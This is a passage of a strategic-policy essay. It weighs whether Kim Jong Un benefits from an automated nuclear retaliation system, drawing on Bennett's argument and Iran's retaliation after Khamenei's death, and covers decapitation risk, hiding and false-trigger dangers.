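If Bennett is right, Kim's state is safer than American policy implies, but Kim himself may not be. The Islamic Republic survived the first day of the war but Khamenei did not, and a dictator is unlikely to be reassured that his government would outlast him. North Korea might also hold together less well than Iran did.

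Bennett's point about intelligence is more reassuring for Kim. If his enemies are unlikely to find him, a strike is less likely to succeed, so he should accept less risk of a false trigger. Hiding protects him without threatening anyone, and he can make himself harder to find with more bunkers, decoys and changes of routine.

The war also suggests that a state can retaliate for its leader's death without automation. Iran fired missiles on the day Khamenei died because it still had launchers and officers with orders to use them. Benjamin Young, writing for the Korea Economic Institute, argues that Iran's mobile launchers and underground depots were too spread out for American and Israeli aircraft to destroy them all. Kim could copy the launchers and depots without changing who can order a launch, but he would find it harder to give officers the same authority because he would have to trust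 them.

That lack of trust is Kim's best reason to want an automated retaliation system, but he may already be getting some of the benefit without one. Bennett treats the law's provision for automatic retaliation as a reason to doubt the American threat, even though nobody outside North Korea has seen a system that could carry out such retaliation. If Washington and Seoul take the law seriously, a real system would deter them only slightly more, but it would carry the full risk of a false trigger.

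The more immediate danger in Bennett's argument is that Kim might start a nuclear war. The American threat to end his regime is meant to deter him. If he concludes that the United States cannot carry it out, he may be more willing to fire a few nuclear weapons in a conventional war he is losing, and he would be alive to give that order himself.
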